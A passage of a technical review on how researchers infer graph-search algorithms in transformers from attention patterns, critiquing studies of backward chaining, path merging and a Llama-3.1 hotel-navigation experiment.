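At the final token, path merging and direct matching may look identical, since both can involve attending to W just once. Which mention of W the token attends to can help distinguish them. The W in the question comes before the description, so under a causal mask its token can't contain anything about the tree, and attending to it can only give the final token the goal. The W in the description may already contain the path when the final token attends to it. Timing is a weaker clue. Merging has to finish before the final token can read the result, but matching could also happen late.

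Xu and colleagues use a single number in place of a profile, the backtracking ratio:

backtracking ratio = attention to edge tokens on the correct path / attention to all edge tokens

Both sums run over all layers. With k branches of equal length, uniform attention gives a ratio of 1/k. Xu and colleagues expect roughly the same value from BFS and take a value well above it as a sign of backward search. The ratio is easy to compute and works well for telling whether attention favors the branch that leads to the goal. But because it adds up the layers, it gives the same result for a path followed from the goal as for one followed from the start, so they had to use attention maps to judge the order. The goal's token in the edge list also counts as part of the path. A model that attended only to that token would get a ratio of 1 without attending to any intermediate node, and direct matching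 might do this.

### Does one layer make one step?

The predictions so far are sequences of steps, but the measurements are sequences of layers. Eberle and colleagues connect the two by assuming that each layer corresponds to one visited node or pair of nodes, and that a layer may check several connections at once. The choice between nodes and pairs changes the predicted depths. If a layer attends to both ends of an edge, BFS gives mean depths of 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0, 1 and 2, and backward chaining gives 1.5 and 0.5. The depths still rise for BFS and fall for backward chaining, but they would not match the table step by step.

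Brinkmann and colleagues' model comes close to taking one step per layer. Its first layer only prepares the edges and the goal, so step s happens in layer s + 1. But if the start is only four edges from the goal, the head in the sixth layer has no edges left to climb and stops behaving like a search head. Averaging over problems of different lengths would therefore mix search and non-search behaviour in that layer.

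In other models, long gaps separate the steps. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained transformers to follow chains of lookups such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b, what is c?". Three models with 12 layers and one head per layer learned chains of three lookups, and only four heads in each did useful work. Although the models were trained the same way, they carried out the lookups differently, except that the first useful head in each linked the two halves of each pair. In a model with 24 layers, trained on chains of four lookups, the useful heads were in layers 14, 21, 22, 23 and 24, so a profile of that model would have shown nothing relevant in its first 13 layers.

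Large pretrained models also seem to have more layers than they need. Hou and colleagues removed 13 of a LLaMA model's 32 layers for one reasoning task and 15 for another, choosing which to remove so that performance on a development set held up. If a model can do without nearly half its layers, it probably wasn't using every layer to carry out a step.

Conversely, one layer can perform several steps. Muşat proves that a chain of D lookups requires at least log₃(2D) layers. The proof assumes that a position can attend only to positions with which it already shares some information, and that it takes in everything stored there. Each position starts with two pieces of information, its token and its place in the text, and can hold at most 3ᵗ + 1 pieces after t layers. A chain of D lookups requires 2D + 1 pieces. By this count, three layers could be enough for 13 lookups, since 27 pieces are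 needed and a position can hold 28. This is a lower bound, and Muşat expects real models to need more layers because of limited capacity and causal masking. But it shows that a profile can skip depths even if the model doesn't skip any part of the path.

Path merging, which can double its reach at each layer, has the same effect. Its timing is hard to predict, because many of the merges that Saparov and colleagues found did not join the largest sets available. Their models had more layers than the task required, so training did not favor merging as fast as possible.

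Step counts can still help rule out a search strategy. Xu and colleagues consider DFS implausible on star graphs because it may have to search every branch in turn, taking up to k × m steps for k branches of m edges. For the star above, that is nine steps, or six if the model settles the last branch by elimination, compared with three for BFS or backward chaining. At one step per layer, nine steps would not fit into the eight layers of their small transformer, though six would. The argument is fairly strong against a DFS that moves one node at a time, but it barely applies to a model that works out pieces of several branches in parallel and then joins them.

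Even so, a lookup that requires the result of another has to happen in a later layer, however many idle layers lie between the two. It is therefore better to check whether attention to W comes before attention to O than whether attention to O peaks in the layer right after attention to W does.

### What averaging over heads can hide

Hou and colleagues list averaging over heads among the limitations of their own study, because heads can have different functions. The hotel shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one head in each layer runs a perfect backward chain, while the other H − 1 heads spread their attention evenly over the room names. If all heads give the same total attention to rooms, the measured mean depth is

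12/11 + (d − 12/11) / H

where d is the depth that the search head attends to. With 32 heads, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the sequence 2, 1, 0 turns into about 1.12, 1.09, 1.06. The goal share rises to only 0.21 at the first step, from a baseline of 0.18. Most readers of such a plot would conclude that the model wasn't searching.

Heads can also cancel out in the mean depth. If one head searches forward from the lobby while another searches backward from W, they are at depths 0 and 2 at the first step and both at depth 1 at the second. The mean is 1 both times, close to the uniform baseline of 1.09. The full profile would show the difference, because it has no attention at depth 1 at the first step, so the mean should never be reported alone.

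Looking at each head separately solves these problems but makes it easier to find the expected order by chance. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, some of the 1,024 heads will favour W, some O and some the lobby, whatever the model is doing. Anyone free to choose among them could probably pick three in the right order for backward chaining. One remedy is to choose the heads on one set of prompts and check their order on another set, with new names and a different layout.

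Low attention can also carry information. Saparov and colleagues found layers in which a token attended strongly to all the other tokens except one, and that one was the token that mattered. When they searched for important attention weights, they therefore tested raising each weight as well as setting it to zero. Brinkmann and colleagues describe a similar case in the last two layers of their model, where the heads attend to the child in every edge except those that leave the current node. In the hotel, with the lobby as the current node, such a head would attend to W, Q, V and M but not to O and G. Its profile would match the third step of BFS. But in their model, such a head raises the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, here O and G, the two rooms it doesn't attend to.

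### Which tokens to measure besides the final one

Hou and colleagues report that the last token's attention gave similar results to the full attention matrix. They tested this on the number-ranking task, where the answer depends on comparing items in a list, and the result may not hold for graphs. If the model merges paths, the last token's attention leaves out most of the computation.

The most important tokens to add are therefore those that name rooms in the description. Eberle and colleagues measured attention from each of them to the rooms mentioned earlier and to the goal, as well as attention from the final token. If the question comes after the description, the start and goal tokens in the question also need a profile, because part of the search may happen at those tokens before any of it happens at the final token.

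The list should also include punctuation and other apparently empty tokens. Brinkmann and colleagues studied a model that used some commas, and some tokens whose content it had already copied elsewhere, as working memory. They call these register tokens. At each one, the model built a separate backward chain from a different node, and it later joined the chains at the final token. In such a model, the final token's attention may jump from the goal to a comma and then to a node several edges higher up. The depth profile leaves out the comma because commas don't name nodes, so the chain would seem to have a gap.

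Each measuring position needs its own baseline because the causal mask hides different rooms from different tokens. By the time W appears in the description, the lobby has appeared three times, O once, and W once in the question. Excluding the current W token, uniform attention over these five mentions gives a mean depth of 3/5, or 0.6, not 1.09. G comes later in the text, so W's token can't attend to it, and O's share of the attention to O and G is 1 whether or not the model has found the right parent. Comparing O with G only works when the goal is in the second branch, such as M. M's token can attend to both, so a preference for G could result from following an edge, though G is also closer to M in the text.

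## Measuring attention in a pretrained model: the Llama-3.1 study

Eberle and colleagues gave the hotel question to two pretrained language models from 2024, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that neither model runs BFS or DFS. Attention instead moves towards the correct path in a way they call "policy-dependent". The work is a case study in a position paper on identifying the algorithms language models use. It covers one small graph, and most of its measurements are consistent with more than one explanation.

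### The prompts and the tokens

The main prompt is the yes-or-no version, which names the goal before describing the hotel. It tells the model to answer only "Yes" or "No" and ends with "Answer:". Eberle and colleagues used the version with the question at the end for a separate analysis of attention from the goal's token.

The study measured attention from the room tokens in the 8B model to test whether the rooms "search over themselves" across layers. It measured attention from the final token to see what the model uses when it answers, and also tracked that token's attention to the response words, apparently the "Yes" and "No" in the instruction.

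All four goals tested (W, Q, V and M) can be reached from the lobby, so the right answer is always "Yes". Without a prompt about an unreachable room, the attention patterns below could come from a model that never follows an edge and only finds the goal's letter in the description or answers "Yes" to everything.

### How much more attention the correct path gets

The main statistical test compares the final token's attention to rooms on the correct path with its attention to rooms on the incorrect one. Eberle and colleagues used a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that here gives each layer its own average level. The outcome was the logit of the average attention a:

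logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

The logit spreads out values near zero, where most attention weights lie. Rooms on the correct path scored 0.33 higher on this scale (b = 0.33, standard error = 0.07, t = 4.51, p < 0.001). Since e^0.33 is about 1.39, their odds are about 39% higher. If rooms on the incorrect path typically get 1% of the attention, those on the correct path get about 1.4%. This difference is small compared with the variation the regression leaves unexplained, which has a standard deviation of 1.67, or a factor of about five in the odds.

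They then ran a paired t-test for each of the 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter as the number of tests grows.

| Layers | More attention to | t |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | incorrect path | −5.34, −4.58 |
| 6, 7 | correct path | 5.68, 12.18 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | correct path | 9.47, 8.97, 4.32, 7.13, 3.84 |
| 16, 17 | correct path | 4.36, 4.60 |
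| 20, 21 | correct path | 3.71, 4.73 |
| 23 | incorrect path | −3.23 |
| 26, 29, 30 | correct path | 3.38, 5.96, 4.00 |

In total, attention significantly favours the correct path in 14 layers and the incorrect path in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. The p-values in the paper match one-sided tests. With two-sided tests, layers 26 and 23 would miss the corrected threshold of 0.05/32, leaving 13 layers that favour the correct path and 2 that favour the incorrect one, so the overall result would hardly change.

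The sample is a bigger problem, because the units in the statistical tests were probably attention heads. Eberle and colleagues don't say what their units were, but a paired t-test with 31 degrees of freedom has 32 pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads in each layer. The regression also fits this reading, since 32 heads × 32 layers × 2 paths gives 2,048 observations, and subtracting 32 layer averages and one slope leaves exactly the 2,015 degrees of freedom in the paper. If so, the small p-values show that many heads in a layer share the preference on this text, but not that the preference would recur with another hotel, other names or another order of description.

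Layer 0 shows roughly how large a difference can arise without any search. No earlier attention has brought the final token information from the rest of the prompt, so its query depends only on that token and its position and can't yet contain the goal. The layer's preference for the incorrect path must therefore come from the letters and the layout, yet its t-value is larger in magnitude than those of 8 of the 14 layers that favour the correct path. The t-values for layers 7, 10 and 11 are much larger in magnitude than layer 0's, but those for layers 14, 20 and 26 are not.

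### Which goal, and which rooms count as the path

The main text describes the attention results for goal W, but the caption of the same figure gives the goal as M, "followed by V and G on the correct path". For the 70B model, the appendix gives W. The goal's identity affects how to interpret the results because W's branch comes first in the prompt's description and M's comes last, just before "Answer:". Heads that favour recent text would produce a preference for the correct path if M was the goal, but would work against it if W was, making the preference more impressive. The reversed preference in layers 0 and 2 is what recency would produce with W as the goal, but this is weak evidence for W, since single letters can also differ in how much attention they attract.

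Averaging the test over both goals would remove the ambiguity, because each goal's correct branch is the other's incorrect branch. Eberle and colleagues show heatmaps of attention from the goal token for all four goals, but their tests on the final token don't combine the goals this way.

The caption also lists V as part of the correct path to M, although the route from the lobby to M goes only through G, so "path" may mean the whole branch. Either way, the path includes the goal, which has just appeared in the question. A model that only looks up W in the description would therefore give the correct path extra attention through W alone. Telling whether the model uses the edge between O and W requires comparing O's share of attention with G's, and the test doesn't separate the two.

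Comparing attention only with a uniform baseline can be misleading, as a study of a different kind of network shows. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines a navigation policy, the part of a reinforcement-learning agent that chooses its next action. The policy can attend to 256 landmarks, and the study tests whether it picks the one on the shortest route to the goal. Over 4,096 pairs of position and goal, that landmark got 1.59 times the attention expected by chance in one trained copy and 1.43 times in another. The landmark nearest to the goal got even more, 2.52 and 1.85 times chance. Routes through the landmark with the most attention were 9.0 and 11.8 cells long, compared with 5.4 for the best landmark and 11.3 for a random one. The policy was attending to the area around the goal, which can look like path computation when the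 only comparison is with chance. In the hotel, too, "more attention to the correct path" should be measured against a model that favours the goal and whatever is near it, because uniform attention is too low a baseline.

### The goal peaks in the middle layers

Eberle and colleagues also report that in the early and middle layers of the 8B model, attention goes to pairs of connected rooms. Attention to the goal W then peaks in layers 13 and 14, and around layer 19 the final token's attention shifts to the correct response. They suggest that attention spreads from each room to the rooms before it, gradually settling on the correct path before the model attends to the goal. They think this points to "a policy-dependent algorithm rather than an exhaustive search like BFS or DFS".

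They don't define "policy-dependent". In reinforcement learning, a policy goes straight from a situation to an action, so the phrase suggests that the model has learned where to look and doesn't work through the alternatives. A conference abstract on the same experiment, *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, goes further and finds no evidence that the model forms or uses an accurate map of the hotel.

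The first part of this reading has some support. BFS and DFS don't favour the goal's branch until they have found the goal, whereas the final token already prefers the correct path in layers 6 and 7. But the tree is only two levels deep, so once the model has encoded the edges, a parallel BFS could search the whole tree in two layers and finish before layer 6. The early preference is therefore evidence against a slow search spread over the whole network, but it provides little evidence about a fast one.

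Backward chaining at the final token doesn't fit well either. It would begin with the goal and then move to O, but the preference for the correct path is strongest in layer 7, well before attention to the goal peaks. The model could still have attended to the goal before that peak. If the extra attention to the path in layer 7 is mostly attention to W, the model may have started from the goal after all.

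Path merging fits the sequence well. W's token in the description can collect information about O and the lobby in the early layers. The final token can then read the result from W in layers 13 and 14 and produce the answer a few layers later. The attention from rooms to earlier rooms supports this only modestly, because the causal mask and the order of the description allow no other direction.

A simple check for whether the letter is mentioned also fits. In the middle layers, the final token would attend to the question's letter where it appears in the description, and the model would then answer "Yes" without using any edges. Researchers could distinguish this from path merging by adding a second building to the description, in which a garage connects to K, and K connects to R and S. The correct answer to the question about R would then be "No", although R appears in the text just as W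 does. If the model answers "Yes", it has probably only checked for the name. If it answers "No", something must distinguish W from R before the answer forms, and researchers could look for the layer where the model's processing of the two prompts diverges.

So "policy-dependent" mostly describes what the model apparently doesn't do. The term doesn't specify which room should get attention in which layer, so a new measurement could hardly contradict it. The claim about the missing map goes beyond the evidence, because the study didn't test whether W's vector contains the information that O is W's parent. Brinkmann and colleagues did test for this kind of information in their small transformer, using a linear probe.

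### The comparison with BFS and DFS

To compare the model with textbook searches, Eberle and colleagues turned from attention to the vectors at the room tokens. For each layer i and each pair of rooms x and y, they computed the inner product of the two vectors:

Vᵢ(x, y) = uᵢ,ₓ · uᵢ,ᵧ

They took the pair with the highest value as the edge the model visits in that layer, which gives a list of one pair per layer. They compared this list with every possible run of BFS and DFS by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another, and by the longest series of correct steps in the right order, with any number of other layers in between. On average, 0.18 of the steps matched for BFS and 0.24 for DFS.

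The paper gives no chance level for these two numbers, but we can estimate one roughly. Seven rooms form 21 pairs, and a full search of the tree covers six edges. If each of the 32 layers picked a pair at random, and we looked for the search's edges one at a time in order, we would find 32/21, or about 1.5, correct steps on average, which is 0.25 of the six. The longest match may also skip steps, so it is at least as long, and random picks would score 0.25 or more. Repeated mentions of the lobby or another way of counting steps would change the exact figure. Even so, 0.24 doesn't indicate a partial DFS, and the gap between 0.24 and 0.18 is no reason to think that the model leans towards DFS.

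A score at or below the random level is odd, but it probably arises because the list contains few different pairs. The same study measured how much the arrangement of the room vectors changes from one layer to the next, using Procrustes similarity, which rotates one set of points to fit another, and centred kernel alignment, which compares patterns of pairwise similarity. From layer 4 onwards, neighbouring layers scored above 0.95. If the arrangement barely changes, the same pair will often have the highest inner product in many successive layers. A list with only two different pairs can match at most two of the six steps, whatever the model is computing.

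Eberle and colleagues also took the high similarity as a sign that the model doesn't proceed in discrete steps, since a step of BFS or DFS might show up as a sudden change. This is a weak test if the vectors come from the residual stream, because each layer adds to what is already there. If a layer adds an orthogonal vector 30% as long as the existing one, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the layer is still 1/√1.09, or about 0.96. A search step that writes "O is the parent of W" into one vector could add much less than 30%.

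It is also doubtful that the most similar pair is the edge the model is visiting. Two rooms can have similar vectors because they play the same role. V and M, for example, are both leaves of the same branch, but no edge connects them. This explanation is likely because the study's t-SNE plot, which maps the vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, shows the non-goal rooms forming a cluster. Inner products also grow with the length of the vectors, so one room with a long vector could dominate the list.

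The comparison therefore counts against only the hypothesis that the model visits one edge per layer in BFS or DFS order and that each visit makes the two ends of that edge the most similar pair. A model that runs BFS in parallel would also fail the comparison, because it handles several edges in the same layer. The comparison doesn't test backward chaining or path merging, because the study has no rollouts for them. The negative result for DFS is slightly more informative than the one for BFS, since DFS does move one step at a time and 32 layers are enough for it to search the whole hotel.

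### What the room vectors show

The same plots also show the lobby's vectors moving away from those of the other rooms over successive layers. The goal W separates from Q, its neighbour in the same branch, mostly in the middle layers, and this separation follows the layers where the final token attends strongly to W. The goal's token in the question follows a separate path and stays closest to the lobby. Eberle and colleagues interpret the separation of W from Q as a competition between the goal and its closest rival, but leave open whether such competition is a general building block of these computations.

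All three patterns have simpler explanations. "Lobby" is a word, occurs four times in the prompt and names the start, while the other rooms are single letters. W differs from Q because the question mentions W, so any head that links repeated tokens would separate them. The goal's token in the question is next to "from the lobby", several words before the description, and tokens early in a text often have similar vectors because of their position. A t-SNE plot can also exaggerate or shrink the distances between clusters, which makes "progressively increasing separation" hard to judge by eye.

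The 70B model showed similar patterns in its attention and its room vectors, and it separated the correct and incorrect paths more clearly. It didn't match BFS or DFS any better. The results are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one network. But both models belong to the same family and were given the same text, so an effect of the prompt's layout would appear in both. The paper shows the 70B results only in figures, without the tests for each layer.

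### Attention to graph nodes in other pretrained models

A study of a different task adds weight to the concern about layout. In *Attention Mechanisms Perspective*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to classify the nodes of a graph, for example by assigning each node a category based on its content and its neighbours. They padded and shuffled the input so that nodes of different kinds appeared at the same positions, then measured attention by position.

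Attention between node tokens depended mostly on position in the sequence. It followed a U-shaped or slanted curve, with a sharp rise at the last nodes. The central node, which the model had to classify, got less attention than many others. Some positions were attention sinks, which attract attention regardless of the token there. Attention from ordinary text tokens to the nodes followed the graph more closely, with direct neighbours of the central node receiving more than second-order nodes. For the hotel, this suggests trusting the final token's profile more than the room tokens' profiles, although the two tasks are too different to be sure.

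Guan and colleagues also tested whether the connections affected accuracy. They disrupted the graph in four ways: (I) swapping whole sets of child nodes between the central node's neighbours, (II) exchanging random numbers of children, (III) shuffling first-order and second-order nodes, and (IV) replacing nodes with unrelated ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Intact | I | II | III | IV |
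|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiCS | 78.6 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| Pubmed | 83.7 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 44.9 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.1 |
| Roman-Empire | 80.9 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 62.9 | 57.8 |

On WikiCS and Pubmed, rewiring the children made no difference, even though the model attended to the nodes. This is the clearest evidence here that a model can attend to a graph's nodes without using the graph. But the claim in the paper's introduction that shuffling the connections had almost no effect is too strong. Accuracy fell by five points on Amazon-Ratings at the mildest level, and by 18 points on Roman-Empire at level III. Training also increased the attention from neighbours to the central node on Roman-Empire, but decreased it on datasets where the model ignored the structure. So attention and use of the graph were related to some extent.

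Node classification doesn't require a path, and a node's own text may be enough to classify it. Insensitivity to the edges is therefore less surprising here than it would be in the hotel, where a model that ignored the edges couldn't tell the way to W from the way to M. The disruption test is easy to apply to the hotel too. If we move W from O to G in the description and keep the same words in nearly the same places, a model that follows edges should change where it attends.

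Guan and colleagues also limited how many links away each node could attend. Intermediate windows gave better accuracy than letting every node attend to every other or restricting each node to its direct links. Models trained with a small window could later run with a larger one. This suggests that training with unrestricted attention leaves a pretrained model without a strong tendency to follow edges, at least on these tasks.

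A planning study comes closer to graph search. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a plan moves coloured blocks from one arrangement to another. On the hardest level, with six blocks and six steps, the models completed 61% and 63% of the plans. The analysis used 400 solved problems from that level, and the models were given the correct earlier steps when predicting the next one.

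Men and colleagues didn't use raw attention. They multiplied each attention weight A by the gradient of the loss L (the prediction error) with respect to that weight, and added up the heads h in a layer ℓ:

flow(j, ℓ) = | Σₕ Aₕ,ℓ(j) × ∂L/∂Aₕ,ℓ(j) |

where j is the token that the last token attends to. A weight counts only if a small change to it would change the error, so heads that look at a token without using it mostly drop out. This deals with one weakness of the attention depth profile, though it is still an estimate based on small changes and not an actual intervention.

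The description of the goal arrangement and the most recent moves were prominent sources for the last token at all six steps. This finding doesn't show which layers the goal's influence occurs in. The prediction became stable between layers 15 and 20 of 32, close to the shift around layer 19 in Llama-3.1-8B. Men and colleagues determined this by converting the last token's vector in each layer into a word and checking whether it matched the final output. Attention outputs yielded the answer more often than feedforward outputs did.

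The influence of the goal is easy to overinterpret, because the model can copy some answers directly from it. In the paper's example, step 4 stacks gray on black, and the goal includes the words "gray on black". But the plan starts by picking up white because white is on top of gray, which isn't stated in the goal. Comparing the flow from the goal between these two kinds of step would show whether that flow reflects planning or copying.

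### No sign of the goal in the earliest layers

Attention to the goal in early layers would fit both backward chaining and direct matching, but neither the Llama-3.1 study nor the Blocksworld study reports it in a pretrained model. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention to the goal peaks more than a third of the way up the layers, and the two earliest layers with a significant preference attend more to the wrong path. The Llama-3.1 study therefore doesn't support the claim that the model goes straight to the goal from the start.

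Indirect evidence from another model suggests that attention retrieves the goal's location in earlier layers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on grid worlds with an agent and a goal. Probes trained on vectors from the end of the prompt found information about the goal's location at layer 7, the earliest of the three layers tested. Their precision was higher at layer 15 and fell again at layer 23. Since only attention moves information between positions, some attention head must have carried the goal's location to the end of the prompt by layer 7, directly or through other tokens. But layer 7 is about a third of the way through the model's 24 layers, and the probes don't show how the model later uses the information. The probes were also small neural networks, which can compute a location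 from information scattered across the vector.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned several much larger pretrained models on star graphs, but they measured attention only in their small eight-layer transformer, because a network trained from scratch has no earlier knowledge that could confound the results. The format of their prompt also makes early attention to the goal easier. It ends with the start, the goal and a marker, and the model predicts the answer from the marker, so a head in the first layer can find the goal by looking one token back. In the hotel prompt, the whole description stands between the goal's first mention and the final token, and a head that looks one token back would find only the word "Answer". Whether the earliest layers attend to the goal therefore depends on the prompt as well as the search procedure, and any comparison between the small models and Llama has to account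 for the difference in prompts.

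## Recognising search that runs backwards from the goal

In some small transformers trained to find paths, the final token attends to the goal in the first layer as the first step of a search. Brinkmann and colleagues worked out the later steps in the most detail, for their six-layer model that finds paths in trees.

### Why climbing is cheap in a tree

In the hotel, a query for the edge that leads into W matches only O → W, so an attention head can put nearly all its weight on that edge and retrieve O. A query for the edges that leave O matches both O → W and O → Q. If they get the same score, each gets a weight of 0.5, and the head retrieves an average of W and Q. The next layer would have to continue from that average. In a full binary tree with ten levels below the root, a downward search may have to cover 2,046 nodes, while going up from any leaf to the root takes ten lookups.

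The difference also shows in models that write out their steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* constructs a one-layer transformer that writes the path from goal to root with a single attention head, adding one parent per forward pass. To write the path from root to goal, the construction uses a second head, which tracks whether the model is still climbing towards the root or already writing the path down to the goal.

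Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, tested both directions on 16-node binary trees, using a two-layer transformer with no feedforward blocks. It reached 99.7% accuracy after two passes through the training data when writing the path from leaf to root, but only 54% after 50 passes when writing it from root to leaf. A model that has to output the first step from the root would therefore benefit from computing the upward path internally first, which requires more layers.

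### How the six-layer model climbs

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model on 150,000 random trees with 16 nodes and at most two children per node. Each prompt listed the 15 edges, then the goal, which was always a leaf, and then the root. The model had to write the whole path from root to goal, and it got every node right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It had only one attention head per layer, so averaging over heads could not obscure the pattern.

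The first layer copies the parent in each edge to the child's token, as the probe results in the first section showed, and copies the goal to the final token. A linear probe trained to read the goal from the final token had an F1 score of 0.03 before the first layer and 1.00 after it.

The following layers contain what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads, which complete the pattern

[A][B] … [B] → [A]

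The first layer combines each B in the edge list with its parent A. If the final token currently holds B, a deduction head finds the matching B in the edge list and copies A to the final token. The deduction head in the next layer can then look for A's parent. An induction head does the reverse, finding an earlier A and copying the B that follows.

For the hotel with goal W, the prompt in the study's format would be "O W, O Q, G V, G M, lobby O, lobby G | W : lobby". The final token is the lobby, and the correct next token is O.

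| Layer | Final token attends to | Node copied | Nodes in its residual stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | – | – | lobby |
| 1 | W in the question | W | lobby, W |
| 2 | W in the edge O → W | O | lobby, W, O |
| 3 | O in the edge lobby → O | lobby | lobby, W, O, and the lobby again as O's parent |
| 4 to 6 | no further step up | – | the same, with O becoming the prediction |

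If the goal were M, the table would have M in place of W and G in place of O. Once the model has written O, the next forward pass starts from O and needs one fewer step. The model copies W in layer 1, finds W's parent O in layer 2, and can answer W because O is the current node. The model therefore always has the longest climb when predicting the first node of the path.

The table doesn't show how the model picks O from the nodes in its residual stream, which is a sum of vectors and not an ordered list. The model has to detect that the climb has reached the current position and then output the node found one step earlier. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the feedforward parts do this check. It reports that positions where the climb should be over attend to themselves in the next layer. This fits a stopping rule but doesn't show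 which part of the model computes it.

### Evidence that the model relies on the climb

*Interpreting Planning in Transformers* is an earlier, much shorter study of a model with the same shape, six layers with one head each. Two of its researchers later worked on the 2024 study, so the two studies aren't independent. In the example tree, where the goal is node 4, the first layer attends to the goal, the second to the edge 0 → 4, and the third to 3 → 0. The fourth attends to both 1 → 3 and the more distant edge 5 → 6. The last two layers are harder to interpret.

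Sheshadri and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another prompt to see whether the output changes. Their paired prompts had the same tree but different goals. Replacing the vector at the goal's position had a large effect on the answer before the first layer but little in later layers, because the model had already copied the goal elsewhere. Replacing the vector at the position that predicts the next node also had a large effect.

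This confirms that the model reads the goal early and only once. But direct matching would also begin by copying the goal, so the result is consistent with both backward search and direct matching. In the example, the model also has to choose at node 0 between 4 and 11, which are the two goals. It can do this without climbing from the goal, because it only has to recognise the goal among the current node's children. A second patching experiment, which used two graphs that differed in one edge, is a little more informative. Replacing the vector at that edge's position changed the answer considerably, so the model does use the edges.

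The 2024 study has a much stricter test, called causal scrubbing. It replaces an activation with one from another input that should carry the same information if the hypothesis is right, and then checks whether performance stays the same. According to the backward-chaining hypothesis, the head in layer ℓ copies the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. In the hotel, the second layer should therefore copy O for both W and Q, and we could swap its output between these two prompts without harm. Brinkmann and colleagues did this with pairs of trees that shared the relevant ancestor, and measured the recovered performance as

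recovery = (loss after replacement − loss of uniform guessing) / (loss of the intact model − loss of uniform guessing)

Recovery was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. This is strong evidence for the climb, because on a long path the shared ancestor usually isn't the answer. A head that carried the answer itself would bring in the wrong answer from the other tree.

However, even a fairly high score on this measure can be weak evidence. The baseline is a uniform guess among all 35 tokens in the vocabulary, which gives a loss of ln 35, or about 3.56. If the intact model's loss is 0.01, a model that picks at random between the two children at a fork, with a loss of 0.69, would still score 81%. Only scores very near 100% should therefore count as support.

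On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still fit the hypothesis, but those in the last two don't. Swapping their outputs makes the model give wrong answers with high confidence.

### Goals that are too far away

With L layers, the climb covers at most L − 1 edges, which is five in this model. But a path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges, and the model solves many paths longer than five, partly through the parallel climbs at register tokens described earlier.

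These extra climbs start before the goal has appeared in the prompt, so they can't be aimed at it. Across 1,000 trees, each register position mostly attended to the same node in the first layer (usually node 6 for position 36). It attended to a different node if its usual one was a leaf or hadn't yet been mentioned. Suppose the final token has climbed from goal G to C and B, and a register that started at B has climbed to E and A. The two chains overlap at B, so copying the register's chain takes the final token from B to A in one go.

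A linear probe could read the expected chains from the register positions after the fourth layer, with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the model uses these chains, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' activations with those from other trees, using only prompts where the model had to choose between children. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five edges, and a clear effect beyond that. The change occurs at the distance expected from the limit of L − 1 edges. It remains unclear how the model finds the overlap and joins the chains, as Maltoni and Ferrara also point out.

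As a last resort, the model uses a rule of thumb that favours the current node's children and avoids leaves. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each of these edges lowers the score of its child and raises that of its parent. If we count every change as one point, then at the lobby O and G each gain two points, while W, Q, V and M each lose one. The rule correctly limits the choice to O and G, but they tie. If G had no children, O would have two points and G none, so the model would avoid the dead end. Probes for the current node's children reached F1 scores of 0.48 after the fifth layer and 0.98 after the sixth, so this information arrives late.

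Such a crude rule works because the long paths in these trees have few forks. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes, leaving three for wrong branches. A path of d edges leaves 15 − d nodes, so the lookahead is at most the smaller of d and 15 − d, and never more than seven. High accuracy on 15-edge paths is therefore not evidence of a 15-step search. Maltoni and Ferrara found that paths of intermediate length were the hardest early in training, which fits this limit.

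Brinkmann and colleagues also repeated the scrubbing test on long paths while leaving intact what the last two heads read from child tokens and registers. Performance mostly recovered at all lengths. This supports their description of the earlier layers but hardly tests the explanation of the last two, because the test didn't scrub most of what those heads read.

### How well the result holds up

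Maltoni and Ferrara retrained the model from the published code and found a bias in the training data. The program that generated the trees added the nodes off the correct path in numerical order, so any parent off the path had a lower number than its children. An edge from a higher number to a lower one must therefore start at a node on the path, and a model could learn this without following any edges.

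The shortcut is useful enough for a model to learn. When Maltoni and Ferrara trained models only to predict whether a leaf was reachable, accuracy was 80 to 90% with the bias and 50 to 60% without it. For the original path-writing task, they report 99.9% accuracy, counting only complete paths as correct, and conclude that the bias doesn't invalidate the backward-chaining account. They say they removed the bias first, but their appendix describes using 150,000 trees from the original data file for this experiment. They also dropped the original study's separate tokens for a node as parent and as child. They describe the same mechanism but report no new interventions on it, so their work mainly replicates the accuracy result.

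The order of the edges is a more serious limitation for anyone looking for the same pattern elsewhere. Brinkmann and colleagues trained on shuffled lists but analysed only prompts that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root. In that order, the causal mask prevents the child token of a lower edge from attending to the edges above it in the tree, so the main climb must happen later in the prompt.

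When the edges are listed in other orders, edge tokens can do part of the search. Sheshadri and colleagues saw the child token in 14 → 10 attend to the child token in 7 → 14 in the second layer and to the one in 8 → 7 in the third. By then, the token for node 10 may hold several of its ancestors, and the final token could pick them up together. That might explain why the fourth layer in their example attended to two edges at once. The hotel description in the Llama study runs from the lobby downwards, so its room tokens could do the same. The lack of a step-by-step climb at the final token is therefore only weak evidence against backward search.

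### Backward search on star graphs

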